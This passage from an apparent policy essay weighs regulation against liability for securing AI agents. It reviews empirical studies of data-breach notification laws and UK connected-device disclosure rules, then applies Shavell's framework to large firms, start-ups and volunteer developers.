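American researchers have studied breach-notification laws for longer, because states adopted them at different times between 2003 and 2018. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used identity theft reports to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 to compare changes in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier draft put the figure at 5.7% (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%) and found that stricter laws did no better than weaker ones.

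*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) examined the effects of the laws' provisions separately, across all the states over about twenty years. It compared each state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar trend before the state's law changed. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%, as did extending the laws to encrypted data. Requiring companies to tell customers, and giving customers a right to sue, reduced reports by only 3–5%. Requiring companies to announce breaches they considered low-risk seemed to increase reports by about 5%.

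These results don't show that companies became more careful. Someone who learns that her card number has leaked can cancel the card, which prevents fraud even if the company's security hasn't improved. Kesari found the largest effects for provisions that help consumers protect themselves like this. The woman with the mail agent can change her passwords, but she can't make fifteen years of leaked letters private again. France's data-protection regulator, CNIL (2025), estimated that the GDPR's duty to notify individuals had produced benefits of €585 million to €1.4 billion in the EU by reducing identity theft, with 82% going to companies. Notification would produce no such saving for leaked letters that nobody uses for fraud.

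In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Greenwood and Vaaler (2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed notification laws. They consider their estimates precise enough to conclude that the laws had no effect. But as Romanosky and colleagues had pointed out, these laws also reveal breaches that companies would once have kept quiet. Better reporting could therefore hide a real fall in breaches.

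Supporters of notification laws expect companies to improve their security for fear of losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this with one bank's debit-card payments at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks around the announcement of the 2014 breach. They compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, a rival chain, with 114 that were farther away. Customers near a Lowe's could switch most easily, but sales at their stores did not fall relative to the others. The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a drop of about 16%, but the estimate for visits is more precise and makes a drop in visits of much more than 5% unlikely. Together with the 6% fall in identity theft that Telang and other researchers had found, this suggests that if the laws work, it is not mainly by driving customers away from companies that have breaches.

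The GDPR introduced its duty to report data breaches together with large fines. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024), a legal analysis, concludes that both encourage companies to improve security but that their effects would be difficult to separate.

### What happened with connected devices

Britain's 2024 rules for connected devices, which require manufacturers to provide a contact for reporting security flaws, are a better guide to what a specific requirement can achieve. In *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) check every year whether makers of popular devices around the world offer such a contact. The share that do rose from 24.0% in 2023 to 35.6% in 2024 and 40.5% in 2025. Some of the new policies cite the British law, and at three of the British retailers sampled, every popular manufacturer had a policy.

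The British law probably caused some of the increase, but the survey has no comparison group and its list of manufacturers changes every year. The share had also been rising slowly before 2023. In 2025, only 27.7% of manufacturers passed a fuller test based on the British requirements, which also covers whether they say when they will respond to reports. Of the 68 manufacturers new to the list, 16 had a reporting policy. Some of the others may not sell in Britain.

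A contact page is one of the cheapest security measures, and anyone can check whether a company has one. If fewer than half of manufacturers do, lawmakers shouldn't expect a general duty to resist prompt injection to quickly make agents more secure. Even simple rules can be confusing. Manufacturers surveyed for the UK government's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* said that complying was more complex, uncertain and costly than they had expected. Many did not know whether the rules covered products that connect through Bluetooth.

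### When rules work better than liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between safety rules and liability. Liability is preferable when companies understand the risks better than regulators do, and when it costs less to administer. Rules are preferable when companies could not pay for all the harm they cause, and when they would often escape being sued.

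Developers usually know more about their agents than regulators do. They see new attacks first and can change a filter overnight, which favours liability over regulation for defences that have to keep up with attackers. But a regulator doesn't need inside knowledge to require that agents keep deleted files recoverable or ask the user before paying a stranger. It may also use the reports required by the Cyber Resilience Act to learn things that no single developer knows.

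The three developers differ in how much they could pay. The large company could cover almost any likely claim. Suppose the start-up has €5 million in assets and one flaw destroys a million users' photos, a loss of €50 per user. It can pay only a tenth of the €50 million, so liability affects it as if the harm were a tenth as large. In the earlier model, a company in that position spent about a quarter as much on security as one that bore the full loss. The volunteer has no assets, so liability gives him no financial reason to secure his agent.

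Shavell thought companies often escape lawsuits when harm is spread over many people, takes a long time to appear or is hard to trace. All of this is true of the leaked archive. The woman would notice the missing photos and money, but her claim for the photos may be too small to take to court, and the product liability directive doesn't cover the money. Developers could therefore avoid paying for much of the harm from all three losses, which is a strong argument for rules.

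It is less clear whether rules or liability cost less to administer. Developers have to pay to comply with rules even if their agents never harm anyone. If 2,000 developers each paid €30,000 a year for an outside assessment, the total would be €60 million a year, and the assessments might prevent little harm if most of the agents had few users. Liability costs nothing to administer until something goes wrong, but a claim for €100 can then easily cost more than €100 to pursue. Collective actions reduce the cost of pursuing claims, and limiting outside assessments to agents that can send money or have many users would reduce the cost of complying with rules.

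Shavell thought society could use both rules and liability. Rules can set a minimum that even a company with no money must meet, while liability gives richer companies a reason to go further when they know of a better safeguard. For agents, that would mean requiring cheap, easily checked protections, such as the recycle bin and the payment prompt, and leaving the design of filters mostly to liability.

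Volunteer developers are the hardest case. By Shavell's reasoning, they should be subject to rules because liability does not deter them, but the Cyber Resilience Act exempts them. Few volunteers would pay €30,000 to have something they give away assessed. A rule requiring only that free software agents come with the sandbox switched on would cost them much less, but nobody has tested whether they would accept even that.
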